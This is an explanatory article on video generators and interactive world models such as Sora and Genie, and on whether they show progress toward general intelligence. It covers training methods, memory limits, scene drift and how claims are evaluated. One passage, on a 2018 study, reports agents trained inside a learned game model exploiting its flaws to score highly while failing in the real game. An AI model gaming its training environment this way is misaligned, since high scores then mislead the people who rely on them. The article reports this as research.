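# Video generators and interactive world models as evidence of progress toward general intelligence

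## What these systems are and what has been claimed for them

A video generator is a machine-learning model that produces a video clip from a written description, a still image or earlier footage. Nobody can steer the clip once generation has started. Sora, which OpenAI announced on 15 February 2024, and Google DeepMind's Veo are both video generators. An interactive world model generates a scene frame by frame in response to actions such as key presses, so a person or a program can move through the scene as the model generates it. The main example is Google DeepMind's Genie, which reached its fourth version in October 2026.

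Developers have presented both as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, as well as tools for film-makers and game designers. They reason that a model has to learn something about how balls bounce to draw a bouncing ball convincingly, and that understanding how the physical world behaves would be a large part of AGI. Critics answer that the clips break physical laws, that objects change or vanish when the camera turns away, and that a model can imitate footage without understanding it. If the developers are right, a striking new release is a reason to expect AGI sooner, though how strong a reason depends on what the models have learned and on what AGI would require.

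### World models, AGI and timelines

Researchers use the term "world model" inconsistently. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes two uses. Traditionally, the term meant an explicit model of an environment's dynamics, which a program can run forward to compare plans. More recently, it has also covered internal representations that capture predictive regularities, even in a network with no separate dynamics model to run. In the broad sense, a world model is any learned predictor of how an environment will change, whether or not it generates images.

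Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write the core idea as a probability distribution:

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1},\, o_{t+1},\, r_t \mid s_t,\, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is a compact summary of the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action an agent takes, $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes next, $r_t$ is a reward that scores how well the agent is doing, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. An agent with such a predictor can plan by summarising what it observes, then repeatedly picking a candidate action and predicting the next state. It compares the predicted outcomes of several such sequences before it acts. The predictor does not have to generate images. For example, MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules, predicts only the quantities it needs for planning.

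A video generator learns $p(o_{1:T} \mid c)$, the probability of a whole clip of $T$ frames given a prompt $c$. An interactive world model learns $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$, the probability of the next frame given the frames and actions so far. The video generator's formula contains no action, which is one reason why, as Zidan and colleagues note, Sora's launch set off a debate over whether such systems are genuine world models. Sora qualifies under the broad definition of a world model but not under one that requires actions.

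*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first Genie model, draws the same distinction, based on training data and user control. It classifies video models as systems that learn from video with text and let the user control the clip as a whole, and world models as systems that learn from video with recorded actions and let the user control each frame. The paper places Genie between the two because the model offers frame-level control but learns from video alone, inferring the actions between frames.

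The missing action limits what a model can be used for. Oh borrows a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl between seeing (what usually accompanies what), doing (what would happen if I took this action) and imagining (what would have happened had I acted otherwise). A model of clips given captions covers seeing, but planning requires predicting the effects of actions. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since a caption can describe an action, such as "a man pushes the cup off the table", and the resulting clip then shows a consequence. But the caption is given only once, before the clip begins, so an agent cannot use it to respond to what it sees.

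Google DeepMind's *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) defines world models as AI systems that "use their understanding of the world to simulate aspects of it", so that agents can predict how an environment will evolve and how their actions will affect it. This definition presupposes that such systems understand the world, which critics dispute. Whether a system must understand the world to simulate it convincingly is an empirical question that the name "world model" does not settle.

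Definitions of "AGI" also differ on whether physical tasks count, and the launch pages for Sora, Genie 2, Genie 3 and Genie 4 all use the term without defining it. If AGI means AI that can do the work people do at a computer, a model of falling objects and walking robots may contribute little to it, but if AGI must also be able to cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, such a model could be close to indispensable. Zidan and colleagues give the usual argument for the second view, which is that language models work on text, lack a grounded understanding of the continuous physical world, and struggle with the sensorimotor skills that animals inherit.

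A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some comparable level of AI, arrives. A forecaster might put 20 percent on arrival before 2030, 50 percent on arrival before 2036, and some probability on it never arriving. New evidence shifts probability between these outcomes. A well-engineered release can shift very little, either because the forecaster already expected something like it by then or because it involves an ability that isn't required for AGI as the forecaster defines it.

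### Training a diffusion transformer on video

Sora's method shows what training encourages such a model to learn. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report that accompanied Sora's launch, outlines the method but omits model and implementation details.

Training starts with compression. Ten seconds of high-definition video at 24 frames per second contain about 1.5 billion numbers (three colour values for each of about two million pixels per frame, over 240 frames). OpenAI trained one network to compress raw video in both space and time into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent representation, and a decoder to turn such arrays back into pixels. Sora learns and generates entirely within this latent space.

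The compressed video is then cut into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture over a short stretch of time. Patches serve the same role in Sora as tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, do in a system such as GPT. A still image counts as a video with one frame, and a longer or wider clip yields more patches, so OpenAI could train on material of any length, shape and resolution. Training on uncropped videos improved framing, whereas a comparison model trained on videos cropped to squares sometimes produced clips with the subject half out of view. OpenAI also trained a separate captioning model to write detailed descriptions of every video in the training set, which gave Sora text to associate with each clip.

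Next comes the noise. Call the clean patches of one training video $x_0$. The training program picks a noise level $t$ at random and mixes the patches with random numbers $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \varepsilon$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1, where the video is almost intact, to nearly 0, where only static remains. The noisy patches go into a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, in which every patch can draw on information from other patches. The network receives the noise level and the caption $c$ as well, and outputs a guess $\hat{x}_\theta$ at the clean patches. A network of this design that learns to remove noise is a diffusion transformer. OpenAI describes the training goal only in words, but the standard loss, the quantity that training drives down,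 is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,t,\,\varepsilon}\left[\, w_t\, \lVert x_0 - \hat{x}_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

The loss is the squared difference between the network's guess and the clean data, weighted by a factor $w_t$ that depends on the noise level and averaged over videos, captions, noise levels and noise. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, whose 2020 paper on diffusion the Sora report cites, had their network predict the noise $\varepsilon$ instead. Since $x_t$ is a known mixture of the clean data and the noise, a guess at one determines a guess at the other, and their version corresponds to the weight $w_t = \bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$.

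To generate a clip, Sora starts from patches of pure noise in a grid of the desired size, removes a little of the noise at each of many steps, and passes the result to the decoder. It can produce all the frames of a clip together. On its launch page, *Sora*, OpenAI said that working on many frames at once keeps a subject the same while it is briefly out of view.

The loss is lower when the network's guesses are closer, on average and number by number, to real footage. When the noise is heavy, many different clips are compatible with the same noisy input, and the guess with the lowest expected error is the average of those clips, weighted by their probability. A network that gets this right at every noise level has in effect learned which clips are likely, and can sample new ones. Training therefore favors learning some physics, because physical regularities help the network make better guesses.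 For example, thrown balls follow an arc in nearly all footage of them, so a network that has learned the arc makes smaller errors than one that has not.

But the incentive is indirect. No term in the formula refers to momentum, the number of objects in a scene, or cause and effect. A bite mark missing from a biscuit affects only a few patches and adds no more to the loss than an equal squared error in the weave of the tablecloth. The loss also doesn't depend on how the network arrives at its guess. A network that has learned a general rule of motion and one that relies on a good memory for similar clips can score the same on footage that resembles the training set. Their results differ only on out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike the training examples in some relevant respect, such as a ball moving faster than any the model has seen. And the loss rewards faithful reproduction of a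 cartoon character hanging in the air before falling as much as faithful reproduction of a real fall.

Soon after Sora appeared, Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, called generating pixels a wasteful way to predict the world, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video" with plans to scale*. LeCun expected the approach to fail because the future of a visual scene is uncertain in too many continuous dimensions, whereas text is easier to predict because it has a finite set of symbols. Meta's alternative, V-JEPA, predicts in an abstract representation space and does not generate images. Diffusion partly addresses the uncertainty, since step-by-step sampling produces one plausible clip rather than a blur of all of them. It does less to reduce the waste, because the model must still spend capacity on details such as a tablecloth.

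### What OpenAI reported in February 2024

The Sora report drew attention mainly for four abilities that OpenAI called emergent, meaning they appeared as the model grew and nobody had built them in or trained for them separately.

- 3D consistency: as the virtual camera moves and rotates, people and scenery move consistently through three-dimensional space.
- Long-range coherence and object permanence: people, animals and objects often persist when something hides them or when they leave the frame, and a character can keep the same appearance across several shots.
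- Actions that change the world in simple ways: a painter leaves strokes that stay on the canvas, or a man eats a burger and leaves bite marks.
- Simulation of digital worlds: a prompt that mentions the block-building game Minecraft yields a clip in which Sora controls the player and renders the surroundings at the same time.

OpenAI described these properties as "purely phenomena of scale" that arose without built-in assumptions about 3D space or objects. It concluded that further scaling was a promising path toward capable simulators of the physical and digital world.

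The evidence was a set of sample videos. The report describes its evaluation as qualitative and does not give the share of clips in which a hidden object persisted or a brushstroke stayed in place. To show the effect of scale, it compares samples generated from the same starting noise and prompts as training compute increases. The samples made with more compute look much better, which supports the view that compute improves quality, but the comparison cannot show that object permanence appears at a particular size. 3D consistency is perhaps the most informative of the four capabilities, because the model had no built-in geometry and had to learn it from the data. In the Minecraft result, Sora produced footage that looks like someone playing the game, but it also generated the player's actions, and no person could take the controls.

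OpenAI was frank about Sora's failures. In the technical report, it wrote that Sora did not accurately model many basic interactions, such as glass shattering, and that eating did not always change the food. Long clips became incoherent, and objects appeared from nowhere. On the launch page, published the same day, OpenAI added that the model could confuse left and right, struggle to follow a set camera path, and show a person biting a cookie without leaving a mark. Yet the technical report lists bite marks left in a burger as an emergent ability, so OpenAI presented the same behaviour as both an ability and a known weakness. Its descriptions of object permanence also differ. OpenAI wrote on the launch page that it had "solved a challenging problem" in keeping subjects the same when they go out of view, but in the report that Sora managed this "often, though not always". Selected clips could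 support either description, and only a count over many unselected clips could decide between them.

### The releases and the claims, 2024 to 2026

Each major release since then came with a statement of what it was a step toward.

- 15 February 2024, Sora (video generator). OpenAI called Sora a foundation for models that understand and simulate the real world, a capability it expected to be "an important milestone for achieving AGI".
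- February 2024, Genie, later known as Genie 1 (interactive world model). Bruce and colleagues trained it on 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games and wrote that its learned actions open the path to training "generalist agents of the future".
- 4 December 2024, Genie 2 (interactive world model, now in 3D). Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, called it the path to training embodied agents, meaning agents with a real or simulated body, safely and with the breadth that progress toward AGI requires.
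- May 2025, Veo 3 (video generator with sound). Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, found it "kind of mindblowing" how well it models intuitive physics, as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabi says world models are making progress*.
- 5 August 2025, Genie 3 (interactive world model, in real time at 24 frames per second). Parker-Holder and Fruchter called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI".
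- 30 September 2025, Sora 2 (video generator with sound). OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) presents it as possibly "the GPT‑3.5 moment for video".
- 1 June 2026, Cosmos 3 (a model that generates video and also predicts actions). The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) advertised "leading physics accuracy" and robots that perceive, plan and act, and made no claim about AGI.
- 27 October 2026, Genie 4 (interactive world model with sound). Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced it with advanced physics and natural human motion. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, repeats the stepping-stone wording, this time for the ability to explore an unlimited range of realistic environments.

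OpenAI's comparisons of Sora with its language models are in effect a forecast. GPT-1, from 2018, was a research model that few people outside the field noticed, and GPT-3.5, from 2022, was the model behind the first ChatGPT. Two of Sora's developers, Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, called Sora "the GPT-1 of video" in a talk shortly after its launch. By The Decoder's account, they expected larger models to learn causality and complex physical processes, as larger language models had learned coherence. With Sora 2, OpenAI placed video at the GPT-3.5 stage about nineteen months after the GPT-1 stage, whereas language models had taken more than four years to make the same progress. If the analogy held, video models were improving more than twice as fast.

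The announcement gives examples but no common measure for comparing the two lines of models. OpenAI wrote that in earlier models a basketball might teleport to the hoop after a missed shot, while in Sora 2 it bounces off the backboard. The company also suggested that the model's mistakes often look like those of an agent that it implicitly simulates. That may be so, but better imitation is a simpler explanation that also fits. Real footage is full of missed shots that rebound, and a model that matches real footage more closely will produce more of them. The rebound is an improvement under either explanation, but it does not show which is correct.

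OpenAI's language also shifted over time. When it released Sora to the public in December 2024, OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) described the model as a step toward models that can interact with the physical world. The Sora 2 announcement speaks of general-purpose simulation and robotic agents, and AGI does not appear in it by name. (OpenAI has since withdrawn the Sora product.)

Google DeepMind's position has changed less. The Genie project began more than two years before Genie 2, and The Decoder quotes a team member recalling that they had always imagined a world model generating an endless curriculum "for training embodied AGI". Hassabis has written more broadly that building world models was always the company's plan for reaching AGI. The abstract for *Genie 3*, a keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, repeats the stepping-stone phrase. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece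 and Chambers, 2026) announced that paying subscribers in the United States could try a prototype.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mean different things by a step toward AGI. In 2024, OpenAI saw Sora as an early form of AGI, a model that would come to understand the world by learning to depict it. Google DeepMind sees Genie chiefly as a training ground where another system is to develop that intelligence. In the Genie 3 demonstrations, that system was SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D virtual settings. SIMA pursued a goal by sending movement commands, and Genie 3, which had no information about the goal, generated what came next. If tests showed that Sora simulated gravity poorly, that would count heavily against OpenAI's argument. Google DeepMind's argument could still hold after a similar result for Genie, provided that agents learned something useful in the generated worlds.

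Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that Cosmos 3 was trained on 20 trillion tokens, including 400 million real and synthetic videos and recordings of human and robot actions, and says the action data distinguishes it from an ordinary video generator. NVIDIA bases its case on another comparison, reporting that Cosmos 3 ranks first among open models on several leaderboards, including Physics-IQ. A first-place ranking does not show how close the model is to correct physics, which is what matters for a robot that has to catch a falling cup.

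### Physics, reasoning and practice

The announcements rest on three claims: that the models have learned physics, that they can reason in pictures, and that they can be used to train agents that act in the real world. Each claim could be true or false regardless of the others.

The physics claim has a modest version and a bold one. The modest version is that generated objects fall, collide and persist roughly as real ones do. Comparing generated motion with filmed or calculated motion can settle this. The bold version is that the model has some internal grasp of physics. Parker-Holder and Fruchter credit Veo 2 and Veo 3 with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics", and Hassabis suggests that such models capture some of the real structure of the physical world. Realistic clips are not enough to establish this, because a model can produce them on familiar material whether it has memorized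 examples or learned rules, and the loss does not distinguish the two. Better evidence would come from situations outside the training data, or from finding quantities such as velocity represented in the network's internal activations. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, an opinion piece published four days after the Genie 4 announcement, argues that convincing fake worlds do not show that an AI understands the real one.

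One claim is that video generators can solve problems by reasoning in pictures. For example, a generator can be given an image of a maze and asked for a clip in which a dot travels to the exit. If the clip is correct, it contains the solution. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* made a general case for this kind of use in February 2024, arguing that video, like text, can absorb knowledge from the internet and represent many different tasks, so video models could serve as planners, agents, compute engines and simulators. Researchers at Google DeepMind later reported results of this sort for Veo 3. The Decoder's *Deepmind says video models for visual tasks could become what LLMs are* describes their proposal that video models could become for visual tasks what large language models are for text, along with LeCun's view that the generative approach is a dead end. Of the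 three claims, this one bears most directly on generality, because much of what made language models look general was their ability to do many tasks from a prompt alone, with no training on each. But a drawn solution has to be correct as well as plausible, and other AI systems may solve the same puzzle with less computation by not drawing anything.

The claim that these models can train agents depends less on how well they understand the world than on whether the training works. A generated world can be useful without being exact, much as a flight simulator with crude scenery can still teach a pilot to land, but the skills learned in it must carry over to places the simulator did not generate. The published demonstrations have not shown this. Parker-Holder and Fruchter presented their SIMA experiment as a test of whether Genie 3's worlds are compatible with future agent training. It showed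 an existing agent pursuing goals inside those worlds, but not that practising there made the agent better. The robotics example for Genie 4 is at a similarly early stage. A Gemini language model writes a plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions, and Genie 4 renders a scene that follows them. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that details and objects can drift as a simulation continues, and that interaction lasts a few minutes.

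Success with agents would still not be enough to reach AGI. Oh lists hierarchical reasoning, long-term planning and forming goals autonomously among the major challenges that remain. A world that stays coherent for a few minutes is also poorly suited to practising a plan that takes a day.

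## How interactive world models respond to actions, and why they drift

An interactive world model generates each frame before the user has chosen the next action. A video generator such as Sora works on all the frames of a clip together, so it can adjust the start to fit the end. An interactive model such as Genie can't revise a frame once the user has seen it, and it builds the next frame from what it has already shown. This lets the user control the scene, but it also lets small mistakes accumulate until the scene has turned into a different one.

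### A world model from 2018

The basic design is older than Sora or Genie. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built small game-playing agents from three separately trained parts, drawing on ideas Schmidhuber had been publishing since 1990.

- An encoder compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. For a car-racing game seen from above, the list had 32 numbers.
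- A dynamics model predicts the next list from the current one, the agent's action $a_t$ and a running memory $h_t$ of what has happened so far. Its output is a probability distribution, $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$, because games contain chance events.
- A controller chooses the action with a single linear formula, $a_t = W_c[z_t\; h_t] + b_c$. In the racing game it had 867 adjustable parameters, compared with about 4.3 million in the encoder and 420,000 in the dynamics model.

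Ha and Schmidhuber let an agent act at random through 10,000 runs of the game and recorded every frame and action. The encoder learned to reconstruct the frames and the dynamics model learned to predict them, and neither received the score. An evolutionary search then tuned the controller. The controller averaged 632 points and missed the track on sharp corners when it received only the encoder's summary of the current frame. Adding the dynamics model's memory raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. The dynamics model had evidently learned something useful for driving by learning to predict frames.

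In a second experiment, the controller trained entirely inside a version of the shooting game Doom generated by the dynamics model, which also determined whether the player had died. The task was to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. In the real game, the best controller survived for 1,092 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to solve the task, even though the generated game did not keep the number of monsters correct.

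Controllers also learned to exploit the model's mistakes. In early runs, one found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber responded by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how random the predictions are. At a temperature of 0.1, the generated monsters never fired. Controllers trained there survived 2,086 steps in the generated game but only 193 in the real one, fewer than the 210 survived by an agent acting at random. At 1.15, they survived 918 steps in the generated game and 1,092 in the real one. A high score in a generated world can therefore mean that the agent has found a flaw in it, and any agent trained inside Genie faces the same risk.

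### Learning actions from unlabelled video

Ha and Schmidhuber had a record of every action because their own agent took the actions. Gameplay videos on the internet rarely come with a record of the buttons the player pressed, and adding one by hand is expensive, so Bruce and colleagues had Genie 1 infer the actions.

Genie 1 also has three parts, but none is a controller, because a person or an agent chooses the actions. A video tokenizer with 200 million parameters turns patches of each frame into codes from a vocabulary of 1,024. A latent action model with 300 million parameters infers what someone did between one frame and the next. A dynamics model with 10.1 billion parameters predicts the codes of the next frame.

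During training, the latent action model consists of an encoder $E$, which looks at the frames so far and at the next one, and a decoder $D$, which has to reconstruct the next frame without seeing it:

$$\tilde a_t = E(x_{1:t},\, x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = D(x_{1:t},\, \tilde a_{1:t})$$

Without a limit on what the encoder could pass to the decoder, it could simply pass a copy of the next frame. Bruce and colleagues prevented this by allowing only eight codes, or at most three bits per frame. Training then favors using those bits for whatever the decoder cannot predict from earlier frames. In a platform game, the scenery and the arc of a fall are fairly predictable, but the player's decision to jump is not. The codes therefore come to represent the player's moves, even though no one has labelled them.

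After training, Genie keeps only the eight codes from the latent action model. A player gives Genie a starting image and picks a number from 0 to 7. The dynamics model predicts the next frame from the image and the chosen code, then predicts each later frame from all the frames and actions so far. It starts each prediction with the frame's own codes hidden and fills them in over 25 steps. Players have to find out by trial what each number does, but Bruce and colleagues found that each number had the same effect from scene to scene.

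The training footage was small and heavily filtered. Bruce and colleagues began with 55 million 16-second clips and kept 6.8 million, at a resolution of 160 by 90 pixels. To measure whether the codes controlled anything, they generated continuations of real clips twice, once with the codes inferred from the footage ($\hat x_t$) and once with random codes ($\hat x_t'$), and compared both with the real frame $x_t$:

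$$\Delta_t \mathrm{PSNR} = \mathrm{PSNR}(x_t, \hat x_t) - \mathrm{PSNR}(x_t, \hat x_t')$$

PSNR is a standard score for how closely one image matches another. To test control, a model generates video using either actions inferred from real footage or random actions, and each result is scored against that footage. A difference of zero between the two scores would mean that the choice of action had no effect. After four frames, the difference was 1.91 for a 2.5-billion-parameter version of Genie on platform games. It was 1.33 for a similar model that inferred actions from tokenized frames instead of raw pixels, although that model's video was slightly better on a standard measure of visual quality. A new release can therefore improve either visual quality or control without improving the other.

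Bruce and colleagues also tested the codes in CoinRun, a platform game that the model had almost certainly never seen. They used the latent action model to label recordings of expert play, then trained an agent to predict those labels. To translate the codes into buttons, they used examples with real button presses. With as few as 200 of these examples, the agent scored as well as one trained on the expert's real actions. This is good evidence that the codes correspond to consistent actions, though CoinRun belongs to the same genre as the training videos. A separate model, trained on robot footage without action labels, learned codes for moving the arm down, up and left.

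Inferred actions still have limits. Players jump at gaps but rarely keep running into a wall, so footage contains little about the effects of actions that people seldom take. A code may also represent a sudden change that wasn't an action, such as an enemy appearing. Eight codes can describe the inputs of a simple game controller much better than the movements of a human hand.

### Recent frames as the only record

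In practice, an interactive world model can take in only a limited number $k$ of the earlier frames and actions when it predicts the next frame:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{t-k+1:t},\; a_{t-k+1:t})$$

In Genie 1, $k$ was 16 frames, and the training clips ran at 10 frames per second, so the model's memory covered 1.6 seconds of play. If a player walks past a coin and comes back three seconds later, nothing in the model's input indicates that the coin was there. The model draws whatever is likely in such a place, which may not include a coin.

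A game engine, the software that runs a conventional video game, keeps a list of every object with its position and properties. Rules update the list, and a separate program draws the current view from it. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the launch, compares Genie with a game engine to explain why it cannot yet replace one. If a player drops a sword in a cellar and returns an hour later, the engine still has the sword's coordinates. Genie has no such list, so anything it retains about the sword must come from the frames in its memory.

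The two designs also differ in what happens after a mistake. If an engine draws the sword badly in one frame, the mistake disappears in the next, because the engine draws that frame from the same correct list. Genie predicts the next frame from a history that now includes the badly drawn sword, and its only correct record of the sword is in any earlier frames still in memory.

Training makes this worse because a model of this kind mostly learns to continue real footage, but during play it has to continue its own output. A slightly smeared tower is a little unlike anything in the training data, so the next prediction is likely to be a little worse, and the one after that starts from an even worse frame. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this accumulation of inaccuracies is why generating an environment frame by frame is generally harder than generating a whole video.

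### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Genie 2 is an interactive diffusion model. Its transformer predicts each compressed frame from the earlier ones and a keyboard or mouse action. To make the model respond more strongly to actions, Parker-Holder and colleagues used classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the predictions made with and without the action. They also showed several continuations from the same starting frame with different actions, which a game recording cannot offer. The clips came from the full model, which was too slow to play in real time. A distilled version, trained to imitate the full one with less computation, ran in real time at lower quality. In one published outtake, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

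Google DeepMind's Genie 3 runs in real time without that caveat. It generates 24 frames per second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds for each frame. Its visual memory extends back as far as one minute, or 1,440 frames, compared with 16 frames for Genie 1. The history it has to process grows as the session goes on, and a longer history takes more computation, which makes it harder to produce each frame on time.

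| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Resolution | 160 × 90 (360p with a larger decoder) | not given | 720p | not given |
| Speed | about 1 frame per second | real time only when distilled | 24 frames per second | real time, frame rate not given |
| Visual memory | 16 frames | span not given | up to one minute | span not given |
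| Length of a session | not given | up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds | a few minutes | a few minutes |
| Control | eight latent actions | keyboard and mouse | navigation and text events | keyboard and live text instructions |

The table draws on Google DeepMind's paper, announcement and product pages, and its gaps for Genie 4 make it hard to tell how much the underlying model improved. Press reports give a figure of two minutes but differ on what lasts that long. Gangwar's *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026) reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. *刚刚，谷歌 Genie 4 发布，120 秒的世界却让我看见 AI 的未来* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes the same doubling as a longer session. 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), which cites The Verge, compares two minutes of coherence with the trial version of Genie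 3. Google DeepMind had already credited Genie 3 with a few minutes of consistency in 2025, so the doubling may partly reflect the limits of the public product and is not evidence that the model's memory doubled.

According to the Genie 4 product page, the drift in visual details and object permanence becomes more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around the scene. Google DeepMind also lists interactions between users and multiple independent agents in a shared environment as an open research problem, as it did for multiple agents in Genie 3. This may be partly because the model relies on a history of frames, which records what one camera saw. Two people in the same generated room would each need their own view, and the model would have to make those views match without a shared list of objects to draw them from.

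### How quickly small errors add up

A simple calculation shows why going from one minute to two is harder than it sounds. Suppose that a scene gets through each second with everything important intact with probability $p$, and that each second is independent of the others. The probability that it is still intact after $T$ seconds is then

$$P(T) = p^{\,T}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the scene has a 0.55 probability of surviving 60 seconds and a 0.30 probability of surviving 120 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured $p$ for Genie. For a 90% chance of surviving two minutes, the scene would have to fail only about once in 1,140 seconds, instead of once in 100. For the same chance of surviving an hour, it would have to fail only about once in 34,000 seconds. Making a session thirty times longer at the same reliability therefore requires failures to be thirty times rarer, even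 if nothing else gets harder.

Real failures are not independent. Because the model builds on its own mistakes, a scene that has begun to go wrong is more likely to get worse, so the risk per second rises during a session. But a brief distortion may correct itself if good frames of the tower are still in memory. The risk also depends on what the user does. Walking around a house and coming back tests the model's memory far more than standing still and watching a river. The risk also changes sharply at the end of the memory span, so in a model with one minute of memory, a return after 50 seconds could have quite different results from a return after 70.

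Differences between scenes also affect how many stay intact. Suppose that half of all scenes are easy, with $p = 0.999$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.981$, so the average is still 0.99. After 120 seconds, 89 percent of the easy scenes and 10 percent of the hard ones are intact. That is 49 percent overall, compared with 30 percent if every scene had $p = 0.99$. A developer who picks demonstrations from the easy half can therefore truthfully show scenes that last for minutes, even though most of the hard scenes a user tries will fall apart in that time.

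### Testing a scene by looking away

The natural test of object permanence is to look at something, turn away, and look back. Google DeepMind has demonstrated this several times. For Genie 2, Parker-Holder and colleagues instructed the agent SIMA to turn around and to go behind a house, to check whether the surroundings stayed consistent. For Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter showed frames from a generated Greek temple at 0, 20 and 40 seconds. The trees beside the building remained the same after going in and out of view. This is impressive because no part of the system explicitly stored the trees' positions, but it is one scene, and 40 seconds is within the model's stated memory.

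Neither the Genie 3 announcement nor the Genie 4 product page gives a success rate. Genie 3's one-minute memory is an upper limit on how far back the model can recall, so it does not show how often an object returns unchanged after 10 or 50 seconds.

The public evidence on Genie 4 is weaker still. Popular AI collected observations about Google's footage from users of the forum Hacker News. One noticed a castle tower that changed from square to round between roughly 0:29 and 0:40. Others described a second castle appearing as the camera moved, and a helmet appearing on a motorcycle's driver. The helmet is the easiest to check because, in Google's published prompt, the driver has no helmet and the passenger has one. The model may have applied the passenger's detail to the driver.

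These reports show that drift occurs even in footage that Google chose to publish. They can't show how often it occurs, because viewers who look for errors report the errors they find. The timings are also unreliable, because Google shortened its demonstration sequences, so eleven seconds of footage may cover more than eleven seconds of simulation. Popular AI proposes a better test: place an object behind a wall, leave, return, and check whether the same object is still in the same place. The test should be repeated over many runs, and the results should include those that look bad. Outsiders have been able to run this test since 18 November 2026, when Google opened the model to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

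Such a test should vary the time away and what happens during that time. If failures depend mainly on the time away, that would suggest the model's memory is too short. If objects change while they are in full view, as the tower seems to have done, more memory may not help, because the model changed them even though the correct version was available.

### Whether there is a persistent world at all

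Critics read drift as a sign that Genie only generates a series of plausible next frames, without representing the world they show. Genie certainly doesn't store a list of objects as a game engine does. But the network could build an internal layout of the scene afresh for every frame, using the frames in its memory, and the temple trees are easier to explain if it does something like this. Even Popular AI concedes that the errors do not show that Genie 4 lacks an internal spatial representation. They show that any such representation is unreliable. This distinction matters for a claim about understanding, even if it makes little difference to a game designer.

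One reply to the critics is that memory will keep getting longer. It grew from 16 frames to 1,440 in eighteen months, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency an emergent capability. If they are right, this supports the view that a video model can learn permanence without anyone building it in. But a longer memory also preserves more of the model's own mistakes, and an hour of video at 24 frames per second is 86,400 frames. A system could save old frames with the camera's position and retrieve only those that overlap with the present view. That would help with a tower, but less with a candle that kept burning while out of view, because the saved frames would show it at its earlier height.

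A more thorough remedy is to give the system an explicit 3D scene. Parker-Holder and Fruchter mention two methods: NeRFs, in which a neural network learns the colour and density of every point in a space, and Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene out of many soft coloured blobs. A building stored in either form stays where it is however long the user looks away. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that Genie's worlds are far more dynamic because the model creates them frame by frame. They have a point, since fixed geometry alone does not determine how a crowd moves or what happens when the weather changes. But the more of the permanence engineers supply, the less we can infer from a stable scene about what the model learned from video, and so about progress toward general intelligence.

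### Gemini as supervisor

Google DeepMind took a third route with Genie 4 by adding other models. According to the product page, Gemini Omni, a Google video generator introduced in May 2026, keeps the simulation close to how things look and behave in the real world. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper reasoning model, supervises events. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the launch post, in which Hadsell and colleagues explain that Gemini watches the scene, breaks a goal into steps, checks the incoming frames to see whether each step succeeded, and changes the plan if the user intervenes.

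凤凰网 illustrates the purpose with a kitchen fire. If a stove catches fire, smoke should appear, then the sprinklers should start, and people in the room should react. A model that predicts frames can produce each of these images but put them in the wrong order, or lose track of the fire when the camera turns to the door. A plan written in words persists outside the frames, so in effect it gives Genie 4 a small explicit state. The research team calls the combination a hybrid world model, and Tejas Kulkarni, a research lead at Google DeepMind quoted by 爱范儿, considers such hybrids an important future direction.

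However, words describe a scene only coarsely. A plan can specify that the sprinklers are on, but it is unlikely to specify the number of windows in a tower or the pattern on a coat. Gemini can notice a missing step more easily than a roof that has changed shape, unless the prompt mentioned the roof. This would fit the viewers' reports, in which mostly details of appearance changed.

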